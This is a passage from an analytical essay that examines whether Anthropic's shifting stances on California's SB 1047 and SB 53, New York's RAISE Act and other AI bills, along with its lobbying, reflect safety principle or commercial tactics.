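Anthropic's demands shrank for two years and then grew again. If it had held one view and waited for the science to advance, they should have grown over time. Amodei's own timetable also called for restraints to be in place at about the time Anthropic was asking only for disclosure.

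Anthropic also made its strictest proposal when it was least likely to bind anyone. In July 2023, the senators were still collecting ideas for a law, while a year later Anthropic faced a bill close to passage. One would expect this pattern from a company that likes regulation more in theory than in practice. The pattern is less clear in 2026, when Anthropic again supported compulsory testing while states were passing laws and members of Congress were drafting them.

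### Google, Amazon and the rules for cloud companies

Anthropic asked legislators to delete SB 1047's identity checks on cloud customers. Google and Amazon, which both sell cloud computing, had already invested in the company. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei guessed that Google's percentage stake was in the "low double digits" and agreed that reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. He said Google controlled no board seats, but the deal came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

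This looks like a conflict of interest, and the request fits poorly with Amodei's Senate testimony. His first recommendation there was to secure the AI supply chain and keep the technology from "bad actors", who he warned might build their own AI from scratch. If such a group rented computers to train a model, an identity check would be one of the few chances to notice. Anthropic argued that the checks overlapped with federal rules and were "outside the scope of developer safety". The second point is true but not very persuasive in a bill about catastrophes, since a model trained by an unknown customer could cause one too.

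Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the rule on uniform prices. That rule covered access to AI models as well as computing power, so it would have applied to Anthropic's own sales, giving the company a reason to oppose it regardless of its investors' interests. But the rule had little to do with preventing catastrophes, so a company concerned only with safety could have made the same request.

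Investor influence can explain only part of Anthropic's position. In August 2024 Anthropic listed the identity checks among its "miscellaneous other issues" and judged that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, even though the checks were still in it. Google opposed the bill, and if Google or Amazon had controlled Anthropic's policy, Anthropic would probably have opposed it too. Amazon may still have influenced the request about identity checks, as Trazzi's account implies, but no published message between the companies confirms this.

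### Principle and tactics after the veto

Newsom's veto gave Anthropic a good reason to ask for less. The company could have still believed in liability but left it out of its proposals as a tactic, because the governor had just rejected a bill that contained it. The veto can't explain the earlier shift between the 2023 testimony and the July 2024 letter. Anthropic defended that new position as the right way to regulate a young science.

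Anthropic's first statement after the veto looks tactical, because the company still wanted an incentive to make safety plans effective but would accept any flexible one with enough support. By 2025 it had stopped asking for such an incentive, and when it endorsed SB 53, it presented disclosure as better than the mandates in SB 1047, not as the most that Newsom would sign.

Anthropic's silence about incentives is not conclusive, because companies rarely complain about a bill they are asking a governor to approve. Still, Anthropic could have called SB 53 a good first step and said that liability or testing should follow. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had always regarded the law as a beginning. His account would be more convincing if Anthropic had said in 2025 what was missing.

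The need to pass something is also a weaker defence of the July 2024 letter than of the SB 53 endorsement. In late 2025 an Anthropic employee replied to critics that the company had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. But SB 1047 had already passed the Senate easily when Anthropic sent the letter, and it later passed the Assembly. The danger was a veto, and when Newsom vetoed the bill he gave none of Anthropic's objections as a reason. Anthropic could not have known in July what reasons he would give, but it did know that he was worried about over-regulation, so it may have hoped that a lighter bill would survive.

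### What Anthropic was willing to pay for

Anthropic offered to accept more liability than it had in 2024, while the bill's opponents wanted roughly no California law at all. But its proposal would have imposed a lighter burden than the July text of SB 1047, which already let juries weigh a company's plan after a catastrophe and also allowed penalties before one.

SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic, but its requirement to publish and justify changes to a safety framework did constrain the company, because Anthropic had not always done this with its RSP. Critics found that Anthropic promised in the first version to plan for a possible pause in training, then later removed the promise without listing the change. In October 2024, Anthropic also removed a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current level. It acknowledged this removal only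 in the change log of a later version.

By endorsing SB 53, Anthropic accepted a rule against something it had done. This is better evidence of principle than its support for practices it already followed. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was also the first major technology company to publish its plan for complying with the law. Anthropic said then that the law meant companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The burden on Anthropic was modest, because a company can still abandon a commitment if it does so openly.

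When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it did not ask for a cybersecurity rule that would have cost it more. Amodei had testified that companies "such as Anthropic" should have to meet stringent standards for protecting their models from theft. SB 53 sets no such standard, and it requires companies to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic mentioned neither gap among the improvements it suggested, though a steady view of the danger would have given it good reason to.

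Start-up investors attacked Anthropic for its positions in 2024, and the White House did so in 2025. Anthropic could have avoided both fights if it had wanted only to avoid regulation, but it might have thought them worthwhile if it wanted to keep its reputation for safety, particularly since its staff and some of its customers valued that reputation.

### When a stronger bill could pass

Anthropic had another chance to support a strong bill in June 2025, with New York's original RAISE Act. Clark objected that fines for minor violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models.

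Clark's objection is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told Newsom ten months earlier. SB 1047 also had a $100 million threshold, and Amodei had written that it would affect large laboratories while "largely exempting smaller players". Clark may have meant companies that are small only compared with Google. Even so, he used an argument about small businesses against a bill that would mainly have constrained Anthropic and its largest competitors.

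Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). That was after the legislature passed the bill but before Governor Hochul and legislators agreed to weaken it. The timing suggests that Anthropic wanted to influence the outcome, but it does not show what the company asked for. Anthropic may also have been preparing for the next year's bills.

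Anthropic acted differently in Illinois, where it endorsed mandatory outside audits when it could have asked for a bill without them, and in Massachusetts, where it disagreed with Google and OpenAI over independent risk assessments. Both bills resemble the outside checks that Amodei described to the Senate, and both would require Anthropic to spend time and money. Its positions on these bills are the best evidence that it accepted SB 53 for tactical reasons and wanted stronger rules.

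A sceptic could answer that audits were easier to accept by 2026. Anthropic was far richer than in 2024, OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, and neither law would let an auditor veto a release. Anthropic's federal draft, which would have overridden the Illinois audits, also makes its support for strict state laws look less firm.

### Lobbying records and insiders' accounts

Federal lobbying records mostly show that Anthropic was spending more, from $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures compiled by LegiList. The quarterly reports for 2025, using the amended figure for the spring, total $3.13 million. These records offer little evidence of whether Anthropic argued for one thing in public and another in private.

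Anthropic spent nearly another $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, so it passed its 2025 total in six months. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that it outspent OpenAI and that its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects. But a company can lobby on AI safety standards to strengthen or weaken them. The totals also cover federal lobbying, not lobbying in California, and Anthropic spent most of the money after the veto of SB 1047.

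Anthropic has lobbied in California on at least one subject where it has a clear commercial interest. *The Data Center Backlash Is Here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) named it among the companies spending money in Sacramento as the industry tried to stop or weaken seven bills on data centres. This shows that Anthropic, like other companies, defends its business when a bill would raise its costs. It is weak evidence about Anthropic's position on the safety bills, because a strong supporter of testing AI models can still want data centres to be easy to build.

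The more serious accusations come from anonymous sources. Critics report that officials and campaigners in Washington and Europe heard Anthropic oppose compulsory safety plans in private meetings, in terms close to OpenAI's. Some also say that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047 and softened its position only under pressure from its own staff. The Anthropic employee who defended the July letter called both claims about SB 1047 false. Outsiders have no good way to decide between a company employee's denial and the claims of unnamed sources.

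Critics citing unnamed sources say that Clark pressed Representative Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to have Congress override state AI laws. The critics have not published what he said, so it is unclear whether he wanted a national standard first, which was Anthropic's public position, or wanted to remove state laws without a strong federal replacement, which would contradict what Amodei said in public the following June.

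Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic's July 2024 amendments "a cynical procedural move", arguing that they touched on the work of every committee in the legislature and so could give each one another chance to kill SB 1047. Anthropic replied that it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. Whatever Anthropic intended, the amendments did not stop the bill in the legislature. Legislators adopted many of them, and the bill went from the Appropriations Committee to the Assembly floor and passed within two weeks.

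Nobody has published Anthropic's requests to Wiener during the SB 53 negotiations, or any communications it had with Amazon and Google about SB 1047. No current or former employee has given a detailed, on-the-record account of how the company chose its positions. The most useful missing document may be the stronger draft that Amodei says Anthropic wrote before SB 53. If that draft included liability, audits or mandatory tests, it would show that Anthropic wanted more than it asked for in public in 2025. His account of a tactical compromise would explain much less if the draft contained only stricter disclosure rules.
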